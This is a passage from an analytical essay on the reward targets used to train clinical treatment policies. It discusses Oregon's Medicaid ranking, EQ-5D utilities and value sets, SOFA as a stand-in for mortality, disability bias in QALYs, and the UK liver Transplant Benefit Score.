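Limits can lead to choices that no weighting would produce. Suppose a fifth treatment, E, scores 0.62 for symptom relief and 0.40 for freedom from side effects. A patient wants as much relief as possible but will not accept a side-effect score below 0.35. He should choose E, because A falls below his limit and B gives less relief. Yet E is not the best treatment for any value of δ. It comes closest when δ is 0.43, where it scores 0.526 and both A and B score 0.543. A lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B would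 on average match E for symptom relief and beat it for freedom from side effects, but if he drew A, he would get the side effects he had ruled out.

The limits are somewhat arbitrary too. With a limit of 0.35, a treatment that scores 0.34 is unacceptable however much relief it brings, while an improvement from 0.35 to 0.70 makes no difference. A very sick patient may have no treatment that meets every limit, and the designer then has to decide which limit to relax. In offline learning, the designer can only estimate from past records whether a new policy will stay within its limits, and these estimates are poor for rare harms.

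### Oregon ranks its treatments

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died amid much publicity. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, describes how John Kitzhaber, an emergency room doctor and president of the state senate, proposed to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list Medicaid would pay.

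The commission collected doctors' estimates of how well each treatment worked, and surveyed 1,001 residents by telephone about how badly various symptoms and disabilities affect people's lives. For its first list, it ranked each treatment by

cost / (improvement in quality of life × years of benefit)

Treatments with the lowest cost per quality-adjusted year ranked highest. Baker's (1999) lecture notes on an analysis by the physician David Eddy give this figure as $122 for removing an inflamed appendix.

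Education Week's *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990) reported that Oregon's preliminary ranking covered 1,600 services and conditions, and that critics objected to how low it placed services for people with AIDS. The commissioners also disliked the list. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman recall that cheap and effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Caps for damaged teeth ranked almost as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. According to CancerNetwork, a medical news site, the commission's chair called the list "disastrous" and complained that the computer had made diaper rash a top health concern.

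The commissioners abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health at the top and those that bring little or no improvement at the bottom. They ranked treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, and then they moved individual items by hand. After further changes to satisfy federal officials' reading of disability law, the list took effect in 1994.

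By 1997, serious complaints about the plan were hard to find. Bodenheimer gives several reasons that have little to do with the ranking method. The plan had extended insurance to more than 100,000 people, the legislature had drawn the funding line so low that most excluded treatments did little good, and doctors occasionally chose a diagnosis above the line to get a patient treated.

### Bad data or a bad principle?

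Defenders of the formula blame the data. The commission's chair, an accountant, had expected to work from existing figures but found that most treatments had none. Baker adds that some treatment categories were too broad and that the commission made errors about outcomes and how long they lasted.

*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with published cost-effectiveness studies. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.08 for the 1990 list, which came from the commissioners' cost-effectiveness formula. It rose to 0.39 for the 1991 list, after the commissioners had introduced categories and moved items by hand, and was about 0.25 for the next two lists. The commissioners' judgment was closer to published cost-effectiveness than their formula was, which strongly suggests that the formula's inputs were poor.

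Eddy also defended the principle. Baker summarizes him as arguing that people who already know the right order don't need a formula, and that some critics had forgotten cost, since the money for one ectopic pregnancy operation would cap 105 teeth. DiPrete and Coffman think the principle itself was at fault, because a ratio of cost to benefit cannot show how important it is to treat a condition.

Better data would probably have removed the strangest rankings, but it would not have settled whether capping 105 teeth is worth as much as saving one woman's life. Eddy proposed asking the public how much they value rescuing other people, but Baker thinks those questions would be even harder to answer than the ones in the original survey.

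This problem comes from adding up benefits across people, which a policy for one patient does not do unless its reward includes cost, as in the Korean diabetes model. But many policies do add up small gains within one patient's treatment. In one of the sepsis rewards, a series of falls in lactate could earn almost as many points as survival. Oregon's commissioners could read their list and see that diaper rash was ranked too high. Doctors could check the AI Clinician's table of 750 states in the same way, but a neural network that works from continuous measurements has no such table.

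Oregon returned to a formula in 2006, when the commission created nine new categories and gave each a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. It multiplied the weight by scores for the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical services. Comfort care has a weight of 65 and treatment to cure or slow a fatal condition has a weight of 40. If their other scores are the same, the treatment for the fatal condition needs an impact score about 1.6 times as high to rank equally. The State of Oregon describes the weights as appropriate in most cases, and the commission still made adjustments by hand. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) reports that the state plans to phase out the list from January 2027, after agreeing with federal officials to remove it from the state's Medicaid waiver.

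### Every choice implies weights

Supporters of a single target can reply that doctors who refuse to write down weights use them anyway. A doctor who picks treatment A over treatment B acts as if δ were below 0.43, whether or not she has thought about δ. Oregon's commissioners also applied weights when they moved items by hand, but nobody outside the room could check those weights.

Unwritten weights can easily be inconsistent, which may harm patients. Suppose a doctor accepts 10 points of side effects to give one patient 2 points of symptom relief, but refuses 5 points of side effects that would give another patient 4 points of relief. Together, the patients get 2 points of relief and 10 of side effects. If she had decided the other way both times, they would have had 4 points of relief and only 5 of side effects.

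Evidence suggests that unaided judgment is unreliable. When Lyu and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers to a medical question was better, any two physicians agreed only about 70% of the time. Doctors also often fail to find out what their patients want. McDougall herself cites Couët and colleagues, who found that few health care providers consistently try to involve patients in decisions and even fewer adjust care to their preferences. Public consultation can also be biased. Oregon held community forums to learn what residents valued in health care, but Bodenheimer reports that two thirds of attendees were health care providers and only 5% were on Medicaid.

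A pluralist can answer that the doctor's two decisions are inconsistent only if her patients want the same things. If the first patient was desperate for relief and the second hated side effects, she may have been right both times, and a policy with one set of weights would have been wrong at least once. If doctors rarely ask patients what they want, a tool such as the treatment ranges from the schizophrenia trial could prompt them to ask. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion can catch some of them, whereas a policy with the wrong weights repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

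These are good answers, but every decision still implies weights, which leaves open who should set them and when. A patient choosing a drug for schizophrenia can often set the weights himself at a clinic visit, but a sedated patient in septic shock can't, and her doctor can't consult her family about them every four hours. Somebody has to choose default weights for her, and a policy that uses them will in effect have a single target. Her family can still tell the doctors on the first day which treatments she would refuse, and the policy can treat those refusals as limits.

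## Do the scores measure what matters to patients?

For a sedated patient, a designer can take default weights from a survey of the public, use an organ failure score, or count only survival. Each of these is a measurable proxy for what matters, which is how good the patient would consider her life after treatment. A proxy may leave out something she cares about or give it the wrong weight.

### What the EQ-5D leaves out

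None of the EQ-5D's five questions is about tiredness, sleep, memory, sight, hearing or relationships, so these affect a patient's utility only if they change one of her five answers. Suppose a translator with a severe infection could take either of two antibiotics, and one of them, gentamicin, sometimes damages hearing permanently. She could lose much of her hearing and still walk, dress herself and work from written texts. If she has no pain and isn't anxious, her utility is 1, the same as before. A policy trained on EQ-5D utilities would get no reward for sparing her hearing.

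*Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* (Cho, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 4,500 people in each country. Respondents answered the five standard EQ-5D-5L questions and eight extra ones, known as bolt-ons, and rated their overall health from 0 to 100. Answers to the standard questions explained 37% of the variation in these ratings in the Netherlands and 25% in China. The extra questions on tiredness and self-confidence explained the most additional variation.

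Some of the unexplained variation comes from noise in the single 0-to-100 rating, rather than from health problems the five questions leave out. In a Hong Kong interview study, *Exploring potential EQ-5D bolt-on dimensions with a qualitative approach*, several participants said they tended to give this rating by gut feeling. But 20 of the 30 participants considered the five questions too few to describe their quality of life. Some wanted more on mental and social well-being, while others thought the questions on mobility, self-care and usual activities overlapped.

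The EQ-5D may indirectly capture problems it doesn't ask about, so it is hard to tell how much an omission matters. For example, exhausted people often cut back on their usual activities, which the questionnaire asks about. *Sensitivity of the EQ-5D-5L for fatigue and cognitive problems* studied people who had had Q fever, a bacterial infection that can cause long-lasting exhaustion. Their fatigue correlated with the standard answers more strongly than fatigue does in the general population, yet adding fatigue to those answers still improved predictions of their overall health ratings. An earlier study of the three-level version found no such improvement from adding a question about energy.

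*Criteria for developing, assessing and selecting candidate EQ-5D bolt-ons* cites research that found the EQ-5D limited in severe mental illness and in vision and hearing problems. The evidence on mental illness is mixed. In *The responsiveness of the EQ-5D and time trade-off scores*, utilities from the UK value set appeared to detect relevant changes in patients with schizophrenia, but a second index from the same questionnaire responded poorly. So the weights, as well as the questions, can determine whether a score detects a patient's improvement. The quality of this research also varies. Finch, Brazier and Mukuria (2017), in *What is the evidence for the performance of generic preference-based measures?*, found 30 reviews of the EQ-5D and four similar instruments, and rated 16 of the reviews good or excellent.

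*Measurement properties of the EQ-5D*, a review of its use in people around 75 and older, points out that researchers would need new valuation studies before they could include answers to extra questions in a utility. One extra five-level question raises the number of possible health states from 3,125 to 15,625, and eight would raise it to about 1.2 billion. If a designer knows that a drug threatens hearing, setting a separate limit on hearing loss is easier than adding a question about it.

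### Whose valuation should count?

Patients fill in the EQ-5D, but the weights used to score it come from members of the public, most of whom have to imagine the states they are valuing. People who live with a long-term condition often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. One reason is that they adapt. They learn new skills, change their plans, and stop comparing every day with life before the illness. Outsiders tend to picture the loss and pay less attention to the years that follow.

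Adaptation can also change how patients answer the questionnaire. A man who gave up hiking because of his heart may now think of reading and cooking as his usual activities, and report no problems with them. His utility then rises even though his heart is no better.

The choice between public and patient valuations can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a man with a badly diseased foot can have it amputated or keep it and live with chronic pain. Members of the public rate life after amputation at a utility of 0.60, while people who had the operation years ago rate it at 0.80. Both groups rate life with the pain at 0.70. Over ten years, keeping the foot is worth 7 QALYs, while amputation is worth 6 by the public's ratings and 8 by the patients'.

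Neither figure for the amputation includes the time it takes to adapt. If his own utility would be 0.60 in the first year, 0.70 in the second and 0.80 after that, ten years are worth 7.7 QALYs, and amputation is still better. But if he has only two years to live, amputation is worth 1.3 QALYs and keeping the foot is worth 1.4. A policy could account for adaptation only if its state included the time since the operation and its utilities changed with that time.

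Using patients' valuations instead of the public's raises the measured benefit of prolonging patients' lives but lowers the measured benefit of curing them. By the public's values, an extra year of life for an amputee is worth 0.60 QALYs, and a treatment that restored full health would add 0.40 QALYs a year. By amputees' own values, the extra year is worth 0.80 and the treatment would add only 0.20. The better people cope with a condition, the larger both changes are.

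Defenders of public valuations point out that the public pays for health care and that anyone may need it. They see a health service as insurance, and think people should choose their cover before they know which illness they will get. They also worry that some patients who seem to have adapted to an illness have only resigned themselves to it. A woman who has waited years for a hip replacement may rate her life at 0.80 because she no longer expects to leave her house. A policy that used her rating would assign little benefit to operating.

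Advocates of patients' valuations reply that someone who has lived in a health state for years knows more about it than someone who has considered it for a few minutes in an interview. They can also point out that the insurance argument is about how to divide a budget. It has little force when a doctor is choosing between two similarly priced treatments for one patient.

The second view seems stronger for a policy that advises individual patients, but it leaves open which of the patient's own valuations to use. Before the operation, the man with the diseased foot has not lived as an amputee either. He may rate life as an amputee at 0.50 today and at 0.80 in three years. A policy that uses his present weights would advise against an operation he might later be glad he had, while one that uses his predicted future weights would go against what he now says he wants.

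### The same patients under a new value set

The UK's new value set shows how much utilities can change when researchers repeat the valuation. The old values were for the EQ-5D-3L, an earlier version of the questionnaire with three levels per question instead of five. For the new set, Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and their coauthors interviewed 1,200 adults using the time trade-off (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). Each participant valued ten health states in 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model supplied values for the other 3,000 or so.

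The worst possible state has almost the same value as before, −0.567 instead of −0.594, but Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) report in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. One reason is that the old value set subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem, and 211 of its 243 states had one.

Most patients are in much better health than these averages, so the effect on them is smaller. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) calculated utilities for 7,169 adults from a 2017 health survey. The average was 0.833 when they converted the answers to the old values and 0.891 with the new ones. In *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses*, Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026) did the same for 1,360 dialysis patients in a European trial,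 and the average rose from 0.716 to 0.796.

The new values raise utilities most for people in poor health, which narrows the gap between poor and good health. Suppose a drug improves a patient's condition without prolonging her life. Under the old values, her utility rises from 0.60 to 0.80, a gain of 0.20 QALYs a year. If the new values for those conditions are 0.70 and 0.825, the gain is 0.125, or 37.5% less. A different drug that gives her an extra year in the poorer condition would add 0.70 QALYs instead of 0.60.

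Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated the QALY gains in 39 NICE decisions about medicines. The gain from the 17 cancer treatments rose by an average of 12.5%. For the 11 treatments that improved quality of life without prolonging life, the gain fell by an average of 37.5%, which raised the cost of each QALY by about 60%. These treatments were for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and plaque psoriasis. Results were mixed for the other 11 treatments, which extended life in conditions other than cancer.

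NICE cautions that few treatments in the sample only improve quality of life, and that most of those had very small QALY gains to begin with, so a large percentage change can mean a small change in health. Lamb (2026), writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the association checked 71 appraisals and found similar variation in the effects across therapy areas. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it was adopting the new values.

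A training target built on these utilities would have changed on the same day. For the patient with advanced cancer, treatment A (five years with fatigue and pain) yielded 3.00 QALYs, with its state valued at 0.60, and treatment B (three and a half years in better health) yielded 3.15. If the new value set puts A's state at 0.70, A yields 3.50 QALYs. B can at most equal that, and only if the value of its state rises from 0.90 to 1. The policy now recommends A, although neither the patient nor the drugs have changed. The 0.70 is hypothetical, but a rise of 0.10 is plausible given that the dialysis patients' average rose by 0.08 from a higher starting point.

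Some pairs of health states have also changed order. Anxiety/depression and usual activities now count for more, and *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics, adds that mobility and self-care count for relatively less. A drug that relieves a patient's anxiety but makes her unsteady on her feet could therefore lower her utility under the old values and raise it under the new ones. In that case, a policy that had learned to avoid the drug would learn to prescribe it after retraining.

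A target based on people's preferences should change when those preferences change, which is why NICE wanted to replace values from the early 1990s. But nobody knows how much of this change in values reflects a change in preferences, because, as Cheng and colleagues note, the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model changed too.

Cheng and colleagues compared the new value set with the 2018 set for England, which NICE declined to use. Both sets use the five-level questionnaire. The average difference across the whole sample was only 0.006, but among people who described their health as very bad, the average utility was 0.313 with the 2018 values and 0.243 with the new ones. Utilities for mild problems seem fairly stable between the two surveys, but a policy for very ill patients would depend more on which survey its designer chose.

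Changing the value set will not reverse every recommendation. Schouten and colleagues recalculated the results of two trials, one of exercise for advanced breast cancer and one of a newer form of dialysis, with several countries' value sets. In both trials, the new treatment produced more QALYs on average with every set, because patients who received it lived slightly longer and had slightly higher utilities. The choice of value set matters most when one treatment extends life more but the other gives a better quality of life, which is also when a doctor would most want advice.

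People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. In a time trade-off, respondents say what they would give up for their own health. The new value set tends to favor life-extending treatments. But OHE reports that when researchers ask how a health service should set priorities for people near the end of life, many respondents prefer improving quality of life to extending it. Both results can be accurate because the respondents were answering different questions.

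### Does a lower SOFA score mean fewer deaths?

SOFA, the organ failure score, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Its designers can check it against deaths, and sicker patients do tend to have higher scores. But for SOFA to be a good training target, treatments that lower the score must also save lives, and a treatment can do the first without the second. Large breaths from a ventilator, for example, can raise the oxygen level in a patient's blood at first but injure her lungs over the following days.

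de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017), in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, tested this with 87 trials in intensive care. For each trial, they calculated how much the treatment changed SOFA and how much it changed the odds of death. They then estimated how much of the variation in the effects on mortality the effects on SOFA could explain. A perfect stand-in for mortality would explain all of it.

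| How the trial used SOFA | Trials | Mortality effect explained | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version | 87 | 9% | Yes |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 3% | No |
| Change from the first score | 25 | 32% | Yes |
| Highest score during the stay | 9 | 36% | No |

Many trials had conflicting results, with a better SOFA score but more deaths in the treatment group, or the reverse. Chance could explain some of these conflicts, because half of the trials had 64 patients or fewer. But de Grooth and colleagues weighted the trials by size, and the score on a fixed day was no better a guide to deaths in the largest trials.

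The result for changes in SOFA matters most for learned policies, because most SOFA-based rewards use changes. Lambden and colleagues call this association strong, and it is for a surrogate endpoint in intensive care, but it leaves about two thirds of the effect on mortality unexplained. The result also comes from changes over days, so it provides little support for rewarding a change over four hours.

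De Grooth and colleagues may also have overstated how much a change in SOFA means. They write that a one-point difference between two groups corresponds to an odds ratio for death of 2. However, they calculated their slope, 0.70, per standard deviation of the score, and they give the standard deviation as 2.64 points. One point is then 0.38 standard deviations, and the odds ratio is

e^(0.70 × 0.38) ≈ 1.3

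If 30% of patients die in the lower-scoring group, an odds ratio of 2 means that 46% die in the higher-scoring group, while an odds ratio of 1.3 means that 36% do. A designer who used the odds ratio of 2 to decide how many SOFA points equal one death would give SOFA far too much weight.

Part of the problem is how hospitals measure the score. SOFA's brain component uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well patients open their eyes, speak and move. Sedation lowers these grades even when the brain is healthy, and de Grooth and colleagues note that staff often disagree about them. They suggest that trials could leave out this component when hospitals cannot measure it reliably.

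De Grooth and colleagues also give a reason for using SOFA even where it predicts mortality poorly. Many deaths in intensive care result from old age or severe chronic illness, which treatment can't change, while organ failure is bad for patients in its own right. A designer who accepts this argument has to show that patients care about the organ failure SOFA measures, which comparing SOFA with mortality can't do.

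### What changed in SOFA-2

The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, updated a score from the 1990s. *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* gives low-dose dopamine as an example of how practice has changed, since doctors have largely replaced it with norepinephrine and vasopressin. Lobo and colleagues say the main changes are to the lung, circulation and kidney components. For example, hospitals can now grade the lungs with a fingertip oxygen sensor instead of a blood sample. The developers had planned to add the gut and the immune system, but they dropped the gut because it did too little to predict outcomes, and the immune system because they lacked a satisfactory way to measure it.

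The revision improved discrimination for mortality only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, which also describes the effect on individual patients' scores as poorly understood. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* reports that the new score is higher than the old one in 11% of cases and lower in others. As with the new value set, switching to the new score can change a policy's reward even when the patient's condition is the same.

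The developers also moved the boundaries between points to match the risk of death more closely. SOFA-2 therefore describes a patient's risk of dying better, but not necessarily how she will live if she survives. They left out the gut because it added little to the prediction of outcomes, though it would matter to a survivor who can no longer eat normally. Researchers have so far judged SOFA-2 mainly by how well it predicts death. They would need to repeat de Grooth and colleagues' analysis to find out whether treatments that lower the new score also save lives.

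### Life after intensive care

Many intensive care survivors have lasting muscle weakness, poor memory and concentration, anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress, which doctors call post-intensive care syndrome. A survivor may leave the hospital with a SOFA score of 0 because her organs work and she is fully awake, even though she can't climb stairs or follow a bank statement. Recovery can continue for many months, so her condition at discharge is a poor guide to her life a year later.

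Suppose two sepsis policies each treat 100 patients. Under the first, 80 survive, of whom 40 live independently and 40 need daily care. Under the second, 78 survive, of whom 65 live independently and 13 need daily care. A policy trained on survival learns to treat patients the first way. If independent life has a utility of 0.80 and life with daily care 0.40, the survivors' first year is worth 48 QALYs under the first policy and 57.2 under the second.

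Which policy is better depends on how bad life with daily care is. The two policies tie if such a life has a utility of about 0.74. Members of the public would probably rate it lower, but some people who have lived with daily care for years might not. Training on survival avoids this dispute by treating all survivors as equally well off, which hardly anyone believes.

The EQ-5D would capture some of the harm that survival does not, particularly weakness, pain and anxiety. But it has no question about memory, so it would capture the survivor's trouble with the bank statement only if she counted handling her finances among her usual activities.

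Dialysis shows how uncertain the size of such harm is. The dialysis patients in Schouten and colleagues' study were 62 years old on average and had a mean utility of 0.796 with the new UK values. Cheng and colleagues report averages for people in England of 0.869 at ages 55 to 64 and 0.855 at ages 65 to 74. The gap of 0.06 to 0.07 equals losing three or four weeks of full health a year. Dialysis typically takes about four hours, three times a week, which adds up to 26 full days a year. By this measure, dialysis patients lose little beyond the treatment time. On Tan and colleagues' five-point scale, by contrast, a survivor who newly needed dialysis usually scored two points below a good recovery.

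The comparison is rough, since the patients came from eight countries and were well enough to join a trial. The gap may be small because the EQ-5D has no question about tiredness, a common complaint among people on dialysis, or because these patients had adapted after at least three months of treatment. Dialysis may also be less bad than healthy people imagine. A designer deciding how much reward to assign to keeping a patient's kidneys working would need to know which explanation is right.

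### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could repeat de Grooth and colleagues' comparison with a different endpoint, testing whether treatments that lower SOFA or prevent deaths also improve how patients describe their own lives a year later. Few existing trials could be used for this, since only 11 of the 87 reported even long-term mortality. Researchers would also have to include the patients who died, for instance by giving them a utility of 0. Otherwise, a treatment that saved very frail patients would appear to make the survivors worse off.

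Missing answers would also be a problem. In the dialysis trial, 24% of the EQ-5D data was missing. When Schouten and colleagues filled such gaps with statistical estimates, fewer patients appeared to be free of problems, which suggests people who don't return questionnaires are in worse health. Some survivors of intensive care can't fill in a form, so researchers would need to visit them or ask their relatives.

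Researchers could investigate why utilities changed by having people today value the same health states with both the old and the new interview method. If the methods gave the same values, differences from the 1990s would more likely reflect changed preferences. Different values would show that part of the reward came from the method. Researchers could test the EQ-5D's five questions by following patients who had to choose between a longer life and a better one, and asking a year later whether they would make the same choice. If answers about tiredness or memory predicted regret better than the EQ-5D did, those questions should probably be part of the target.

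Studies that follow patients from before an operation until years after it could measure adaptation, but they can't determine whether a policy should use the patient's valuation from before the operation or after it. A surgeon could still tell the man with the diseased foot how other people rated their lives before an amputation and three years later, then ask him what he would choose.

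## Who loses when a score decides: age, disability and the law

If the man with the diseased foot has it amputated, later decisions about his health will still use the public's utility of 0.60. Suppose he and a neighbor in full health both catch a heart infection, and surgery would give each ten more years. The neighbor's surgery would be worth 10 QALYs and the man's would be worth 6. Critics of the QALY object that saving his life counts for less because of a disability that has nothing to do with his heart.

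### When the lower value changes the treatment

A policy choosing only for the amputee would still recommend the surgery, since 6 QALYs are better than none. The lower value matters when two patients need the same bed or organ, or when the reward includes something his disability does not reduce, such as the cost of treatment. Suppose a drug keeps a patient alive for $40,000 a year, and the designer values a QALY at $50,000. Each year on the drug adds $10,000 to the reward if the patient is the neighbor and subtracts $10,000 if he is the amputee. A policy trained on net benefit, like the one for diabetes in South Korea, would treat only the neighbor.

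Side effects can have the same result. Suppose each man has two years to live, or three if he takes a drug that lowers his utility by 0.25 for all three years.

Neighbor: 2 × 1 = 2.00 without the drug, 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 with it

Amputee: 2 × 0.60 = 1.20 without the drug, 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 with it

The policy recommends the drug to the neighbor, who gains his extra year, but not to the amputee. If it used 0.80, the rating amputees give their own lives, it would recommend the drug to him too, because he would score 1.65 with it and 1.60 without it. The result also depends on whether the reward multiplies utility or subtracts from it. The Korean model multiplies utility by a fraction for each health problem, and a drug that took away a quarter of each man's utility would be worth taking for both. Chen and Marrero's hypertension policy subtracts a fixed burden for medication, but that burden is too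 small to matter in most decisions.

Defenders of the QALY point out that a low utility also leaves more room for improvement. An artificial leg that raised the amputee's utility from 0.60 to 0.80 would add 0.20 QALYs a year, while a policy trained on survival would get no reward for providing it. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announces research that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage people with disabilities. This finding is compatible with the arithmetic above if larger gains from some treatments make up for smaller gains from others. But those larger gains would not help the amputee if he needs a treatment that prolongs his life.

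### States below zero

Some health states have a negative utility because survey respondents, on average, consider them worse than being dead. Suppose a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis is in a state valued at −0.2 and develops pneumonia. With antibiotics she would live two more years.

Antibiotics: 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 QALYs

No antibiotics: 0 QALYs

If a patient's health state is scored below zero, a policy that maximizes QALYs would let her die, even if nobody intended that, because each additional year of her life would lower the total.

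This problem has mostly not arisen in QALY policies for chronic disease because their patients are in better health. Utilities in the Korean model, for example, never fall below 0.70. It would be harder to avoid in intensive care, where even patients who will recover well can spend weeks in a terrible state. Suppose a man spends 30 days on a ventilator at a utility of −0.3 and then lives ten years at 0.7. His total is about 7 QALYs. If the designer counts only the days in the hospital, the total is −0.025, and an early death scores higher. Crediting survivors with the QALYs they can expect after discharge would correct this for him, but not for the woman with multiple sclerosis.

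Schneider's *The QALY is ableist* (2022) makes the ethical case against negative utilities, which rate some health states as worse than being dead. Analysts apply the public's ratings to people living in those states, whatever those people think of their own lives, so prolonging such a life counts as a loss. Schneider concludes that the practice is "unequivocally ableist", meaning that it devalues people because of their disabilities, and should stop. His survey of British adults supports him, since 39% preferred the worst state on the questionnaire to being dead.

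One reply is that the other 61% would rather be dead than in that state, and a measure that ignores their answers misrepresents them. Their preference is a good reason to let them refuse treatment, but it does not justify withholding antibiotics from someone who wants them. Another reply is that QALYs measure the value of treatments, not of people. That distinction may hold in a price negotiation, but it means little to a patient whose treatment would earn a negative reward because it keeps her alive.

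A more practical defense is that no committee would recommend letting patients die because of a negative total. That is probably true, and it shows how much a committee's judgment protects patients. A learned policy lacks this safeguard unless its designer adds one, such as a rule that the policy never recommend withholding life-saving treatment the patient has not refused.

### Repairs and their costs

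The simplest repair is to raise every negative utility to zero. Two years with multiple sclerosis then score the same as death, so the policy earns the same reward whether the woman lives or dies. Any small cost or side effect of the antibiotics would make letting her die the higher-scoring choice. The floor also removes the reward for relieving extreme suffering. If a painkiller improves a patient's state from −0.5 to −0.1, both numbers become zero and the policy earns no reward for prescribing it.

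A designer could instead move the zero point. Schneider argues in another chapter that no theory requires death to have a value of zero. If being dead is valued at −0.6 a year, below the worst state in the UK's value sets, every year of life counts as better than death. Over a fixed period, this is the same as adding 0.6 to the utility of each year lived. But it gives length of life more weight relative to its quality. For the patient with advanced cancer, ordinary QALYs narrowly favored treatment B (three and a half years at 0.90) over treatment A (five years at 0.60). With the new zero point, A scores 5 × 1.2 = 6.00 and B scores 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25.

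A third method gives every added year of life the same value, for instance 0.85, whatever the patient's health. Ten extra years would count as 8.5 for either the amputee or his neighbor. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway are still valued as usual. The table compares the methods, assuming the cancer patient would live one year without treatment.

| Method | Two years at −0.2 (death scores 0) | A year's relief from −0.5 to −0.1 | Cancer treatment chosen |
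|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QALYs | −0.4 | +0.4 | B, by 3.15 to 3.00 |
| Floor at zero | 0 | 0 | B, by 3.15 to 3.00 |
| Dead at −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | A, by 6.00 to 5.25 |
| Equal value for added years | +1.7 | +0.4 | A, by 4.00 to 3.03 |

With equal value for added years, the cancer patient's fatigue hardly counts, because most of her remaining years are added ones. If two drugs each added ten years to the amputee's life and one also relieved his pain during those years, both would earn the same reward. The method is also awkward for reinforcement learning. A system can calculate an ordinary QALY reward from the patient's current state, but to determine whether this year is an added one, it has to estimate how long she would have lived without the treatment.

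Using the patient's own valuation avoids most of these problems if she can give one. When she can't, a designer can still use QALYs to choose among treatments with similar survival and leave the decision to stop life-saving treatment out of the reward.

### Livers for those who gain most within five years

A score that ignores quality of life can still favor one group over another. Since 20 March 2018, the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has offered many donor livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. Before then, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain, livers went to transplant centers by geographic zone, and within each center by how urgently patients needed one. The new score is

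predicted days alive in the next five years with the transplant − predicted days alive in the next five years without it

The highest possible score is about 1,825 days, or five years. Allen and colleagues used national records to build two statistical models, one predicting survival on the waiting list and the other predicting survival after the transplant. They then simulated outcomes for a separate group of patients under three rules, which gave livers to those with the greatest need, those likely to do best afterward, or those with the greatest difference between the two predictions. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and chose the third rule.

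The scheme is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it shows what can happen when a health service makes real decisions by maximizing predicted survival. Consider two hypothetical patients:

| Patient | Years alive without transplant | Years alive with transplant | Total gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 32 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Aged 64 | 1 | 14 | 13 | 4 |

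The older patient gets the liver because she would die sooner without it. The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years, but 25 of them fall outside the limit. With a ten-year limit, the older patient would still come first, with a counted gain of nine years against seven. The younger patient would come first only if the limit exceeded 16 years. Like a discount factor, this seemingly technical setting determines how much of each patient's future counts, which can change who gets the liver.

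Attia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of age by calculating scores from representative synthetic data and the records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The median score was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although standard severity scores, including MELD, were almost the same in both groups.

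Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which had a median of 263 days in the older group and 861 in the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant was 1,599 days in the older group and 1,573 in the younger. Both figures are close to the five-year maximum, so the score could give little credit for younger patients' tendency to live longer after a liver transplant.

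Giving the liver to the older patient first can still be the best choice, because both patients can live if another liver becomes available within three years. This works only if the younger patient is offered a liver in time. Attia and colleagues found that older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, which requires at least 49 on UKELD, the British severity score. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very urgent disease.

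The predictions may also be inaccurate because of short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data, as Attia and colleagues warn. When a patient gets a transplant, nobody can observe how long he would have lived without it. If doctors used to move the sickest young patients to the front of the line, the young patients left in the waiting-list records would be healthier, and a model trained on these records could wrongly predict that young patients can safely wait.

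The scheme's early results were good when judged by its own aims. Allen and colleagues report that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after joining the list improved, with no harm to survival after transplants. According to Attia and colleagues, livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older ones, and death rates became equal across ages. This benefited older patients, who had been more likely to die waiting.

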